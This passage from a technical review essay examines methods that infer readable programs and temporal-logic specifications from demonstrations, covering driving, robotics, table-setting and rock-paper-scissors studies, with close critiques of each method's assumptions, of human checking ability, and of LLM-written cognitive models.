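`AND flip(L(front_car − left_car; −4.92, −6.53))`
`AND flip(L(right_car − left_car; 2.95, −1.67))`

Each name stands for a car's position along the road. In the researchers' paraphrase, the driver changes lane when approaching the car in front, if the car on the left is farther away than both the car in front and the car on the right. The formula doesn't strictly require the car on the left to be farther away than the car on the right. If the car on the right is 2 units farther ahead, the third line is still true 83% of the time. The chance of a lane change is the product of the three probabilities, so it is one in eight per step when all three quantities are exactly at their thresholds.

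The names of the actions need the same care, because their meaning depends on the observation model. AMRL's instructions require a user to write that model, list the possible actions and choose the operations that programs may contain. In AMRL's *2D Merge, Human Demonstrations*, "faster" means an acceleration of exactly 4, but in AMRL's *2D Highway Env (Pass Traffic)*, it means heading for a speed of 40. The only other actions in *2D Merge, Human Demonstrations* are "slower", which means an acceleration of −4, and lane changes to the left and right, so Plunder has to label driving straight ahead at a steady speed as speeding up, slowing down or changing lane.

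### Starting from video or from named actions

Dang-Nhu's *PLANS* starts from video, which is further from named actions than Plunder's signals. *Programming-by-Demonstration for Long-Horizon Robot Tasks* (Patton, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) presents PROLEX, which starts from actions that already have names.

| Method | What a recording contains | What people label or write beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- |
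| Plunder | Control signals, speeds and positions | The list of actions and the signal each one produces |
| PLANS | Video | Actions and facts about the scene, in the training videos only |
| PROLEX | Named actions on named objects | The whole recording, plus the properties and relations of the objects |

PLANS trains a neural network to infer from a video what the agent did at each step and what was true of the scene, such as whether the way ahead was clear. A rule-based solver then searches for the program with the fewest branches and loops that fits all the videos. If a robot moves three times and stops at a wall, the network should output "clear, clear, clear, not clear", and the solver can return `while front_is_clear: move`.

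The solver is exact, so a single mistake by the network can ruin the result. If the network labels a step "not clear" when the robot moved on that step, the correct program no longer fits. In tests on the shooting game Doom, with 25 videos per program, more than 99% of the programs had at least one such mistake. Even a decent network could produce this rate. If mistakes in different videos were independent, only about 17% of videos would need to contain one.

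Dang-Nhu's PLANS drops unreliable videos. The network gives a confidence for each item it reports, and a video's confidence is that of its least certain item. PLANS first removes videos with uncertain actions, then removes those with the most uncertain facts about the scene, one at a time, until the solver finds a program. Without filtering, 25.8% of the programs behaved correctly from new starting positions. Filtering with fixed thresholds raised this to 77.5%, and removing videos step by step raised it to 88.0%. An earlier neural method trained on the correct programs reached 78.4%.

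PLANS discards what the network probably misread, which is a better criterion than AI-Interpret's practice of discarding what is rare or hard to describe. But its stopping rule assumes that some program in the language fits every correctly read video. The test data satisfy this assumption because programs in that language generated them. A person might make a real exception that the language can't express, and PLANS could then keep discarding videos until a simpler, wrong program fits the rest.

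PROLEX avoids perception errors by assuming that perception is already solved. In its main example, a hotel worker shows a robot how to collect dirty sheets. In the first room, the worker opens the laundry bin, puts in the one dirty sheet, leaves the clean one and closes the bin. In the second room, both sheets are dirty and go into the bin. The recording is a list of 12 named actions, and PROLEX is also given data on which sheets are dirty and which bed they lie on.

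PROLEX first replaces each object with its type, so that "grab sheet 1" and "grab sheet 3" become the same symbol. It then looks for a short pattern that matches the resulting string. A repeated part of the pattern becomes a loop and an optional part becomes an "if", which gives an outline of the program with gaps for the objects and conditions. PROLEX uses a language model to generate candidates for the gaps, and a logical check rejects outlines that can't lead to the recorded actions. For example, the check rejects a program that grabs every sheet, because it would grab four sheets and the worker grabbed three.

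Patton and colleagues tested PROLEX on 120 problems involving household chores. It found a program that fitted the recording within two minutes in 80% of them. In 81% of those cases, or about 65% of all the problems, the program matched the intended one after a single demonstration. A standard solver solved 25% even when given the correct outline. A language model writing the programs on its own solved none, though this result involves models from 2023 or earlier.

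A single demonstration fits many possible conditions. If the three dirty sheets were also the only white ones, "grab the white sheets" would fit just as well. The grammar prior could not settle a tie like this in Stop the Fall, but a language model has learned that laundry bins go with dirty sheets, so it can choose "dirty" as a person would. That word then comes from what the model has learned about hotels, and the program would be the same if this worker had been sorting by colour.

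## Formulas that state the task, and whether people can check them

PROLEX's program for the hotel laundry tells a robot what to do at each step. One could also describe the same demonstration with a formula for what it achieves: every dirty sheet ends up in the bin, and the bin ends up closed. Researchers call such a formula a *task specification*.

The formulas for Nim and Mouselab-MDP are true or false of one action in one state, while a task specification is true or false of a whole run. "Visit A before B and never enter C", for example, becomes:

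`ALWAYS not(in_C) AND EVENTUALLY in_A AND EVENTUALLY in_B AND (not(in_B) UNTIL in_A)`

ALWAYS means at every moment of the run, and EVENTUALLY means at some moment in it. A direct route and a long detour can both satisfy the formula, so a planner or a learning algorithm still has to find a route. The formula still applies if someone moves A to the other side of the room, which would make a copied route useless.

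People can also use a specification to judge a run that nobody yet knows how to carry out. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, compare this to showing a friend a video game, where the friend can tell whether a mission has succeeded long before they can complete one. A specification is then faithful if it sorts good runs from bad ones as the demonstrator would, which is hard to test when every recorded run is good.

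### Learning the rules for setting a table

Shah and colleagues build every specification from three templates:

| Template | Formula | Example from setting a dinner table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A condition always holds | `ALWAYS safe` | The person's wrists stay clear of the centrepiece |
| A subtask gets done | `needed(v) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY done(v)` | A bowl that the meal requires ends up in its place |
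| One subtask precedes another | `needed(v) IMPLIES (not(done(w)) UNTIL done(v))` | The large plate goes down before the small one |

The researchers supply the candidate conditions and subtasks, and the code that checks whether each condition holds in the recorded positions. The algorithm only selects the clauses for the formula.

The prior includes each safety condition and each subtask with a probability of 0.8, so a formula with a given safety condition is four times as probable as the same formula without it. LPP's grammar prior, by contrast, penalises every extra predicate. The researchers tried three priors for the order of the subtasks. The first puts all the subtasks in a single sequence. The second shuffles them and cuts the list at random into separate sequences, with no fixed order between the sequences. The third arranges them in trees, where each subtask must come before everything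 below it on its branch.

A true likelihood would require a model of how people move, which the researchers didn't have, so they count clauses instead. A formula with N clauses joined by AND has 2^N combinations of truth values, and only one of them makes the whole formula true. If all combinations were equally likely, a random run would rarely satisfy a long formula. A run that does satisfy it is therefore strong evidence for it:

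P(run | φ₁) / P(run | φ₂) = 2^N₁ / 2^N₂, if the run satisfies both formulas

"Visit A and B" has two clauses, and the longer formula above has four. A run that satisfies both formulas is 4 times as probable under the longer one, and five such runs together are 1,024 times as probable. In a simulated task with a fixed order, this likelihood recovered the specification better than one that gave the same score to every formula a run satisfied, which favoured simple formulas that specified little of the task.

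However, clauses aren't independent. `not(in_B) UNTIL in_A` already requires the agent to reach A, so `EVENTUALLY in_A` adds nothing. Including it still doubles the likelihood that the scoring rule assigns to every run. After ten runs, the longer formula has 1,024 times the likelihood of the shorter one, although both accept exactly the same runs. Exact minimisation would delete the redundant clause.

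Counting clauses also ignores how easily a run can satisfy a rule by accident. For example, almost every run avoids C if C is a small corner of a large room. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2018) and *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) account for this by using a model of the environment, including its random events. The later method also made longer runs practical, because its computation time grows polynomially with the length of the run instead of exponentially.

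### What the experiments recovered

In the simulated tasks, an agent visited points on a map while avoiding randomly placed threats. When three of five points had a fixed order, ten demonstrations were enough to put the true formula among the five most probable. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2021), an extended version of the work, adds a task with no fixed order, where ten demonstrations made the true formula the most probable. An earlier method, TempLogIn, found none of the temporal rules when limited to three clauses, and with five or ten clauses it did not finish within 24 hours.

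The researchers then recorded six people setting a table, 71 times in total, with up to eight pieces. The true formula has 12 clauses. One protects the centrepiece, eight require the pieces that the meal needs, and three set the order for placing the large plate, small plate and bowl. With the prior that uses separate sequences, the true formula was always among the five most probable. With the tree prior and all 71 demonstrations, the most probable formula also required people to place the fork before the spoon.

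Shah and colleagues report over 90% similarity between the learned and true specifications. They measure similarity as the number of clauses two formulas share, divided by the number that appear in either. The formula with the fork rule scores 92% (12/13). A formula that omitted the centrepiece rule would also score 92% (11/12), but a robot using it could knock over the centrepiece.

The fork rule is odd because four of the 71 demonstrations break it. Shah and colleagues say they set ε, the likelihood's parameter for such violations, so that one violation cancels four satisfying demonstrations. The rule gains a factor of 2 from each of the 67 demonstrations that obey it, or 2^67 altogether. But each of those demonstrations contributes a factor of 2^13 to the score of the 13-clause formula, so the four violations should cancel 16 of them and lower the score by a factor of at least 2^208.

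The printed formulas instead give ε a value of about 103 for this task and use it directly as the score of a violating run, compared with 2^12, or 4,096, for a run that satisfies the true formula. Four violations then reduce the total score by a factor of only about 2^21, and the fork rule wins easily. If the program followed the printed formulas, then, leaving the prior aside, it would have made a rule of any ordering that more than about 84% of the demonstrations happened to follow. Alternatively, the random search may have failed to find the better formula.

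The 2021 version also learns from bad runs. An expert watched 24 simulated air-combat exercises and judged whether the pilots had achieved each of three objectives. On exercises held out from training, the learned formulas had F1 scores of 0.67, 0.71 and 0.88, compared with 0.53, 0.53 and 0.48 for recurrent neural networks, which had learned to always predict the most common outcome.

One objective was to lose no more than 25% of the friendly aircraft. The vocabulary contained a condition almost identical to this, and the learned formula included it. But the formula also required that nobody fire on the bombers, that the friendly side shoot down 75% of the enemy aircraft, and that the bombers reach the target area and release their weapons. Shah and colleagues explain that these events often accompanied success. A mission that turned back early without losing any aircraft would therefore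 violate the formula even though it met the objective.

The mistake is easy to see in the formula, though it wouldn't be in a network's weights. This is partly because the objective has a one-line definition to compare the formula with. Someone who didn't already know the objective might conclude from the formula that the commander cared about enemy losses.

### Demonstrators who take detours

Shah and colleagues treat a rule as more probable when every run obeys it. Chou, Ozay and Berenson, in *Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, look for rules that the demonstrator went out of their way to obey, reasoning that a person who does this probably had to.

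An assumption of this kind is needed when all the examples are good ones, because formulas that are too weak also fit them. The formula `true` accepts every demonstration, and so does "visit A or B" when the person visited both. Chou and colleagues assume that the demonstrator's cost, such as the length of the route, is at most 1 + δ times the lowest cost of satisfying the true specification. Any run that costs less than the demonstrator's cost divided by 1 + δ must therefore break that specification.

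If a person walks 22 metres, visiting A and then B, and δ is 0.1, the shortest permitted route must be at least 20 metres long. A 12-metre route that visits only A would satisfy "visit A or B", so that formula can't be right. The algorithm repeats this argument. It proposes a formula that fits the demonstrations, searches for a shorter route that satisfies the formula, and adds any such route to a list that later formulas must reject.

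The order of A and B is harder to learn. If A is closer to the start, going there first is also the shortest way to visit both, so the demonstration fits "visit both in any order" equally well. Chou and colleagues show how another demonstration can settle the question by visiting A first even though visiting B first would have been shorter. A larger δ makes the method more tolerant of clumsy demonstrators, but a detour then has to be longer to count as evidence.

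The method can also learn where A and B are. A shortest path bends only where a constraint forces it to, so a bend suggests the edge of a region. Chou and colleagues use the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard conditions for a local optimum under constraints, to solve for regions that would make the recorded path locally optimal. They tested the method on a simulated robot arm and a quadrotor, and on a real arm.

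Under mild assumptions, the algorithm returns the shortest formula consistent with the demonstrations, if one exists. It would probably leave out an unnecessary fork rule, because the rule would lengthen the formula without explaining any extra cost. But it would also leave out a real rule that added no cost, such as "never enter C" when C was nowhere near the route. The guarantee also depends on finding lower-cost runs when they exist. For robots with complicated dynamics, the researchers used a faster search that can miss such runs, so it could accept a formula that is too loose.

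### A formula and a controller trained against each other

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) generate their own bad runs in *Interpretable Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. They use *signal temporal logic* (STL), which adds numerical thresholds and time windows to the temporal operators. For example, an STL formula can require a car's speed to stay below 5.55 from step 24 to step 46. The formula's *robustness* is the margin by which a run satisfies it. If the car's top speed in that window is 5, the robustness is 0.55.

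The method alternates between training two neural networks. One represents an STL formula and learns to separate the expert's runs from bad ones, with a penalty for complexity. The other is a controller that learns to produce runs with high robustness. The method then labels the controller's runs as bad, adds them to the data and retrains the formula, and repeats this until the formula can no longer separate the controller's runs from the expert's. This follows the design of generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces imitations and another learns to detect them.

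In one test, a simulated car approaches a crossing in fog. The driver can't see whether a pedestrian is there, but can see whether a car in the next lane stops. After three rounds of training on a dataset that began with 800 runs, the formula was, with the variables renamed:

`(ALWAYS[45,47] other_speed > 2.35 AND ALWAYS[20,57] own_speed > 1.31 AND ALWAYS[24,46] own_speed < 5.55)`
`OR`
`(EVENTUALLY[42,55] other_speed < 2.94 AND EVENTUALLY[20,57] own_speed < 0.01 AND ALWAYS[24,46] own_speed < 5.55)`

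The numbers in square brackets are the first and last time steps of each window. In Liu and colleagues' English reading, the car should keep moving if the other car doesn't stop, and should come to a full stop if the other car slows down. In both cases, it should stay below 5.55 in the middle of the run.

The English reading is reasonable for the recorded runs, but the formula is looser because it contains an OR where the English has two "if" sentences. If the other car drives at a steady 2.5, both of the formula's conditions are true, so our car may either stop or carry on. In the recordings, the other car always satisfied exactly one condition, so this never happened.

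A more serious gap is that the formula requires the car to stop at some point between steps 20 and 57 but doesn't specify where. A car could satisfy the formula by stopping at step 21, well before the crossing, and then driving over the crossing while the pedestrian was there. The controller didn't do this in the tests that Liu and colleagues show, but a new controller trained on the same formula might.

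Some of the numbers may also be weak evidence of the expert's rules. After the first round, the car drove so fast that it stopped a long way ahead of the other car. The limit of 5.55 appeared later and excluded such runs. It could therefore simply separate the expert's runs from those of an early, bad controller, and the expert may have had no speed limit in mind.

In a simpler test, a robot had to visit A or B, then C, while avoiding an obstacle. The learned formula leaves out the obstacle, because the runs could be separated without it and the training favours short formulas. The formula also allows the robot to reach A as late as step 14 and C as early as step 12, so it doesn't strictly require A to come first. This method can thus omit conditions that are part of the task, whereas Shah and colleagues' scoring rule tends to add unnecessary ones.

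A person can add a missing rule to a formula by hand, which is an advantage over a copied policy. Liu and colleagues added a speed limit of 10 to the car's formula, then lowered it to 4 for imaginary road works and retrained the controller. The controller stayed within the new limit, although the expert's own runs exceeded it. This kind of repair depends on someone noticing what is missing.

### Sixty-two people check specifications

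*STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people can check such formulas. It first reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed formal specifications were interpretable. None had tested the claim on anyone other than its own authors.

For their own experiment, they recruited 62 adults from the general public and from research groups that work on formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems. Participants saw the starting position in a game of capture the flag on a grid, along with an STL specification for the blue team's plans. They had to decide whether the specification was valid, meaning that every plan that satisfied it would win, whether no plan could satisfy it, or whether it allowed plans in which blue lost. Each person first practised with feedback, then judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60.

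Participants got an average of 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing among the three answers would give 33% on average, and always answering "valid" would give 50%, because half of the specifications in the set were valid. Some participants may have seen that a specification was invalid but lost the point by choosing the wrong reason, so 45% probably understates how well they could tell valid specifications from invalid ones.

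People were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose, and both effects were large (d = 0.82 and d = −1.12). Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Someone who pictures the car stopping at the crossing and waiting there would likewise approve the car formula. Finding the fault requires looking for a bad run that the formula accepts.

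Each specification appeared as a raw formula, indented English text, or a decision tree. People tended to prefer the text, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy. This is evidence against the idea that a predicate dictionary can make a formula checkable, because the text version already replaced every symbol with English. Longer and more deeply nested specifications weren't significantly harder, but all the specifications had between 17 and 49 symbols, so the experiment provides little evidence about very short or very long ones.

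Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (ρ = 0.279, p = .019), and scores still varied a lot among the 13 who rated themselves as familiar. Those 13 were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. More educated participants did better in the main analysis (p = .014), but the correlation was not significant in a simpler follow-up test (p = .079).

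Siu and colleagues didn't train one group and compare it with another, so their results don't measure the effect of training. They describe earlier experiments by Vinter with a different specification language, in which years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. Short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly. Siu and colleagues suggest that practice at finding ways to break rules, which auditors have, might help more than practice at writing rules.

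### Checking, predicting and following

Predicting an agent's next action from an action formula is a narrower task than the one in this experiment, because the reader only has to apply the formula to each possible action in one given state. Experiments by Greenman and colleagues, whose data Siu and colleagues reanalysed, are a closer comparison. Students and researchers who knew temporal logic judged whether a particular run satisfied a formula. They did better than the capture-the-flag participants, though they also had more trouble with runs that didn't satisfy the formula. They had only two answers to choose from and more relevant training, so the difference in their results doesn't show how much easier the task was.

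Deciding whether an action formula is *safe* is closer to what Siu and colleagues tested, and may be harder. A task specification states conditions on the whole run, but with an action formula the reader has to work out which states the policy will lead to before checking what happens in them. In the Pong tree that Bastani and colleagues repaired, a program found the starting positions in which the paddle would miss. The low scores in capture the flag give little reason to think a person reading the tree would have found those positions.

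People had even less to do in the experiments with flowcharts and written instructions. They only had to find their next click, and the researchers had already calculated how much each strategy would earn. Someone can follow "click on leaves until you find a 48" perfectly without being able to tell whether it is a good strategy, so Siu and colleagues' result doesn't cast doubt on those experiments. But high agreement scores don't show that people could have caught a bad instruction, and the bias towards approving specifications suggests that they might have followed it.

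### Asking people about runs instead of formulas

Siu and colleagues propose several ways to improve the scores, including showing people example runs next to a specification and asking them which of several specifications is valid, rather than whether a single one is. They did not test these ideas.

Software can do part of the checking. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) presents a method for checking whether any signal can satisfy a set of STL requirements. This can expose requirements that contradict each other, much like the "no plan" answer in capture the flag. It can't show that consistent requirements allow a wrong outcome unless someone also specifies that outcome. The paper still describes STL as intuitive, but it warns that language models make mistakes when they translate requirements into STL and need accurate human supervision.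 That supervision requires much the same skill that the 62 participants lacked.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a method for people who know what they want but can't write it in logic. Users don't have to read formulas. They label individual runs as acceptable or not and, if they can, answer questions in plain language. Each label eliminates every candidate formula that disagrees with it. If each label eliminated half of the remaining candidates, 20 labels would reduce a million formulas to about one.

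In the crossing example, a user who saw the car stop early and then drive on past the pedestrian would reject that run at once. But labels can only separate formulas that disagree about some run. If every candidate formula lacked a condition on the car's position, they might all accept that run, so the algorithm might never show it to the user.

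## Programs written by language models to match observed behaviour

If every candidate formula lacks a condition, labelling more runs can't add it, so someone has to extend the vocabulary. A language model can do this during the search because it writes code and can define new tests as needed. For example, Human-Interpret had no predicate for the rule of stopping after two 24s in a row, but a Python program can express it by comparing the last two values with 24.

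In these methods, the language model proposes programs and a score on recorded behaviour determines which ones to keep. *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (Castro, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025) uses FunSearch, a tool in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the best programs found so far. On data from three species doing a classic reward-learning task, the programs outperformed the best existing cognitive models for each species.

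Researchers still limit what the programs can express by choosing the inputs. A program that receives only moves and rewards can't describe someone who plays differently after hesitating.

### One round of the search

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and language models play rock-paper-scissors against simple bots. A game lasts 300 rounds, and a win earns 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Seven of the 15 bots follow a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing the move that beats their own last move. The other eight adapt to patterns in the player's moves. The human data come from existing recordings of 411 people, most of whom played one game. In late 2025, the researchers had each of four language models play 20 games against every bot.

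They searched for programs with AlphaEvolve, a successor to FunSearch, separately for people and for each language model. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the code, starting from a template that gives all three moves the same probability. Each round of the search has four steps:

1. **Propose.** The prompt contains a parent program, a few earlier programs and their scores. The language model returns small edits to the parent.
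2. **Fit.** A program can have up to ten adjustable numbers, such as a learning rate. Gradient descent finds the values that make the recorded moves most probable, with up to ten random starting points.
3. **Score.** The program predicts the moves in games that step 2 did not use. A second score measures how complex the code is.
4. **Mutate.** Programs with a good combination of the two scores become parents for the next round.

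The prediction score is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the program gave to the moves actually played. If those probabilities were 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5 over three moves, the score would be the cube root of 0.0625, or about 0.40. Random guessing scores 0.33. A fairly simple program written to match Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.491, so it typically gave the model's actual move a probability of about one half.

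The best programs predicted people about as well as a recurrent neural network did, and predicted three of the four language models better. They also beat a standard model from behavioural game theory on all five sets of games. Wang and colleagues calculated these scores on games that AlphaEvolve had not used, but they used the same games to choose among three runs of the search, so the scores are probably slightly too high. The network had the same advantage.

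### Keeping the programs short

For the complexity score, Wang and colleagues used Halstead effort, an old measure from software engineering. It counts the operators in the code (such as + and =) and the operands (variables and constants):

effort = (n₁/2 × N₂/n₂) × (N₁ + N₂) × log₂(n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of different operators and operands, and N₁ and N₂ count every use. The line `value = value + rate * error` has three operators, each used once, and three different operands used four times in total. The line's effort is 2 × 7 × log₂ 6, or about 36. Renaming `rate` to `regret` would leave the effort at 36, so the measure can't detect a misleading name.

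The researchers then selected the simplest program whose prediction score was within 0.005 of the best. The program selected for the human data still has about 50 lines and ten adjustable numbers, and it carries 33 numbers from one round to the next. A specialist can work through it, but it is much harder to understand than the leaves-first rule. Wang and colleagues call the programs human-readable based on the simplicity measure and their own analysis, but they did not test whether other readers could understand them.

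### What the programs revealed about the players

Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 won more often than people and found the bots' patterns sooner. GPT OSS 120B, a smaller open model, got worse as the games went on. The selected programs all learn which moves have paid off and keep a record of the opponent, but this record differs:

| Player | What the program records about the opponent |
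| --- | --- |
| People, GPT OSS 120B | How often each move has come up |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro | How often each move follows each other move |
| GPT 5.1 | How often each move follows each pair of moves |

The difference comes down to a single line. With the names simplified, the program for people has:

`history = (1 - rate) * history + rate * opponent_move`

The program for Gemini 2.5 Pro has:

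`table[previous_move] = (1 - rate) * table[previous_move] + rate * opponent_move`

In both, `opponent_move` is a list of three numbers, with a 1 for the move played and a 0 for the others. Suppose a bot cycles through rock, paper and scissors. If the rate is low, `history` settles near one third for each move, so it doesn't help predict the next one. The row for rock in `table` comes to record mostly paper, so the program for Gemini favours scissors after the bot has played rock.

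Wang and colleagues conclude that the stronger language models win more because they keep a more complex model of the opponent. The code supports this less clearly than the table does. If the rate in the program for people is close to 1, `history` contains little except the bot's last move. The program also stores 27 values for how well each reply has worked given the player's own last move and the opponent's history. With a high rate, these values are enough for the program to learn that scissors wins after rock, so it could beat the cycling bot too. Replacing `table` with `history` in the Gemini program and refitting it would show how much the larger table matters.

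The program for people could also be cruder because one set of fitted numbers has to describe all 411 of them, while each language model has its own set. If some people track sequences and others don't, the program that best fits everyone may describe neither group. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their program describes average behaviour and that expert players would probably look more sophisticated.

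The scores also do not determine the size of the table very precisely. The programs for the two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 predicted one another's games almost equally well, with differences of at most 0.017, although one of them tracks pairs of moves and the others track single moves. As in Stop the Fall, several descriptions fit nearly the same behaviour. Wang and colleagues state that they regard the programs as hypotheses, not as the true mechanism.

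### Thirty guesses about a stranger

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ROTE, a method for predicting an agent's actions from about 20 observed steps. Evolving a program, by contrast, takes thousands of recorded moves. ROTE prompts a language model to write 30 Python programs that might explain the observed steps. It weights each program by its posterior probability, as Logical Program Policies does with formulas, and predicts the next action by a weighted vote.

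The prior is the probability that the language model would write the program. It is the product of the probabilities of the program's *tokens*, the short pieces of text that the model produces one at a time. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a program with 100 extra tokens has a prior about 38,000 times lower. The likelihood can offset this after a few observations. With six possible actions and an assumed error rate of 10%, a correct prediction multiplies a program's weight by 0.9 and a wrong one by 0.02, so three more correct predictions would outweigh the 100 extra tokens. The prior favours short programs, and it also favours familiar ones because a language model gives common code a higher probability.

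Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid world, where agents walk around and carry coloured blocks, and in a simulated household. The table gives the share of correct predictions for the best version of each method. AutoToM infers an agent's beliefs and goals.

| What the methods predicted | ROTE | Language model predicting directly | AutoToM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next ten actions of agents following a script | 52% | 34% | 20% |
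| Next ten actions of people acting out the scripts | 33% | 18% | 16% |
| Next tool chosen by a language model doing chores | 54% | 33% | 5% |

ROTE is clearly the best of the three, but its predictions of people's actions were wrong two thirds of the time. Jha and colleagues also report that it predicts people as well as other people do. For scripted agents, ROTE did not do significantly worse than human predictors (p = .31 for one step and p = .17 for several), but this does not show that the two are equal. People were better at anticipating a clockwise patrol or an agent carrying blocks to a corner, and ROTE was better at some repetitive patterns. The language models had only 8 to 16 billion parameters, and Jha and colleagues expect more capable ones to do better on the harder tasks.

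### Names and comments that don't match the code

A predicate in a domain-specific language has a fixed definition that researchers can check once, but a language model invents new names for every program. The search scores programs only on what the code does, so inaccurate names and false comments don't lower a program's score.

In the program for GPT OSS 120B, a comment describes one step as a "regret" update that "models counterfactual learning", which means learning from what the other moves would have earned. But the code only reverses the sign of the error for the chosen move and applies the result to both other moves.

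Suppose all the values are zero, the learning rate is 0.5, and the player loses with rock against paper. The program divides the points by ten, so the loss counts as −0.1. Paper would have tied and scissors would have won 0.3. Counterfactual learning would leave paper at 0 and raise scissors to 0.15, but this code raises both to 0.05. Wang and colleagues nevertheless list this program in their summary as making counterfactual updates based on the opponent's actual move. They had removed some comments by hand to make the code easier to read, but this comment remained.

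"Regret" has a different meaning in two of the other programs. In the program for GPT 5.1, it refers to what the other moves would have earned. In the one for Gemini 2.5 Flash, it pulls the values of unchosen moves towards a neutral reward, which is closer to forgetting. A reader who compared the programs by their variable names would think that all three players shared a trait, but only the program for GPT 5.1 uses "regret" to describe it.

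A name can also be wrong about time. The program for people has a "stickiness" bias, which Wang and colleagues describe as a tendency to repeat one's last move. The relevant lines, simplified, are:

`last_choice = state.choice`
`values = values + stickiness_bias * last_choice`
`state.choice = choice`

The program runs after each round to predict the next. After round 10, `choice` is the move from round 10, but `last_choice` still holds the move from round 9, because the program saved it one round earlier. The bias in the prediction for round 11 therefore applies to the move from round 9. A positive bias would fit a player who alternates between rock and paper, even though that player never repeats a move. The program for Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly applies the bias to the most recent move. Wang and colleagues also credit the Gemini 2.5 Flash program with stickiness, although its only term of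 this kind makes repeating the last move less likely.

These mistakes don't make the programs predict any worse, but they matter because Wang and colleagues rely on the names to conclude that stickiness is the most common bias across players.

One of ROTE's programs for the household contains a function that loops over the furniture and objects but does nothing with them, although its name, `parse_scene_graph`, suggests that the program works out where things are. The function ends with the comment "do whatever is most helpful here", and the code that chooses actions never calls it. That code selects "Explore" whenever the tool is available and moves on to the options for picking things up only if it isn't. If the agent can always explore, the program makes the same prediction every time, and its code for picking up and placing objects has no effect.

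One safeguard is to replace the program's names with neutral ones, delete its comments, and have someone describe it again. Any mechanism that appears only in the first description probably came from the original names or comments. For the stickiness bias, running the program on a few made-up moves would be enough to show which one becomes more likely.

### Better scores from invalid programs

A program can also get a good score by using information that the person didn't have. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, built a search called DisCo that tries to prevent this. Before fitting a program, its *Validator* checks four things:

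- The program gives the same output every time it receives the same input.
- It predicts a choice without access to that choice.
- Its predictions stay the same when the Validator scrambles the data from later trials.
- It doesn't use negative list positions, which in Python count from the end and could reveal the final trial.

Another component, the *Cleaner*, looks for fitted numbers that vary little between people or that rise and fall together. It prompts the language model to remove or merge them, and it keeps the shorter program if the fit is about as good.

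The researchers tested both components on a planning task in which 548 people made 200 pairs of choices. The table shows Bayesian information criterion (BIC) scores, where lower is better, over five runs that started from a standard learning model.

| Components used | Programs with random output | Programs that used the choice they had to predict | BIC (mean ± standard deviation) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
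| Validator and Cleaner | 0% | 0% | 221 ± 2 |
| Validator only | 0% | 0% | 218 ± 3 |
| Cleaner only | 14.3% | 2.3% | 199 ± 38 |
| Neither | 17.8% | 2.5% | 158 ± 66 |

The search with no checks scored 158, by far the best result and well below the 255 of a standard model of the task, but Kwon and colleagues suggest that the violations may have produced the low scores. The large spread between runs is also a warning sign. A researcher who saw only the score could mistake it for a major discovery. The effect did not appear in every case, as a search with neither component that started from a more elaborate model scored 225, no better than with the checks.

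A fitted parameter can also change meaning between programs. In three example runs with the Validator, β measured how consistently a person picks the better-looking option, and it rose with IQ (correlations of .14 to .17). In one run without the Validator, which had a BIC of 173, β fell with IQ (−.13). These correlations are small and Kwon and colleagues chose the examples, but they show that β needn't measure the same trait in two programs, even if the name is the same.

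The same problem affected GeCCo, an earlier method in which the language model could also edit the code that calculates the score. In each of three tasks, only three of its five final programs were valid. Some of the invalid programs used the responses they were supposed to predict, while others had errors such as probabilities that didn't add up to one. DisCo's final programs were valid in all 15 runs, partly because DisCo rejects invalid programs during the search.

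The score comparison is harder to interpret. In a memory task with about 50 test questions per person, GeCCo's valid programs had an average BIC of 838, where lower is better. A model that predicted each answer by tossing a coin would score about 69. A program can do that much worse only if it gives almost no probability to some of the answers people gave. Kwon and colleagues suspect overfitting, because GeCCo fits and scores its programs on the same data.

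ROTE would have benefited from a check like DisCo's Validator. Jha and colleagues instructed the language model to write programs that always choose the same action in the same situation, and ROTE's weighting of the programs relies on this. But one of their sample programs picks a random direction, so its weight depends partly on chance, and the Validator would have rejected it.

An account can pass all four checks and still be false. In a task where the best of three options keeps changing, the standard model explains differences between people by how strongly they react to good and bad surprises. DisCo found a program with a better score that explains them by how quickly people forget the options they haven't chosen. Both accounts are valid, readable and psychologically plausible, but they make different predictions. If the forgetting account is right, people should be slower to return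 to an option the longer they have ignored it. The new account can therefore be tested on behaviour that wasn't used to choose it.

### Programs that repeat the literature

A language model's training data includes descriptions of many of these tasks, so a program that looks like a discovery may be a textbook model with new variable names. Wang and colleagues' prompt makes this more likely because it describes the model as a renowned expert who should draw on knowledge of the scientific literature. They report that nearly all of the best programs for people and for Gemini 2.5 Pro use Q-learning, and they take this as a sign that Q-learning is an important part of the behaviour. But Q-learning is one of the first things an expert would try, and the same language model wrote all the programs, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

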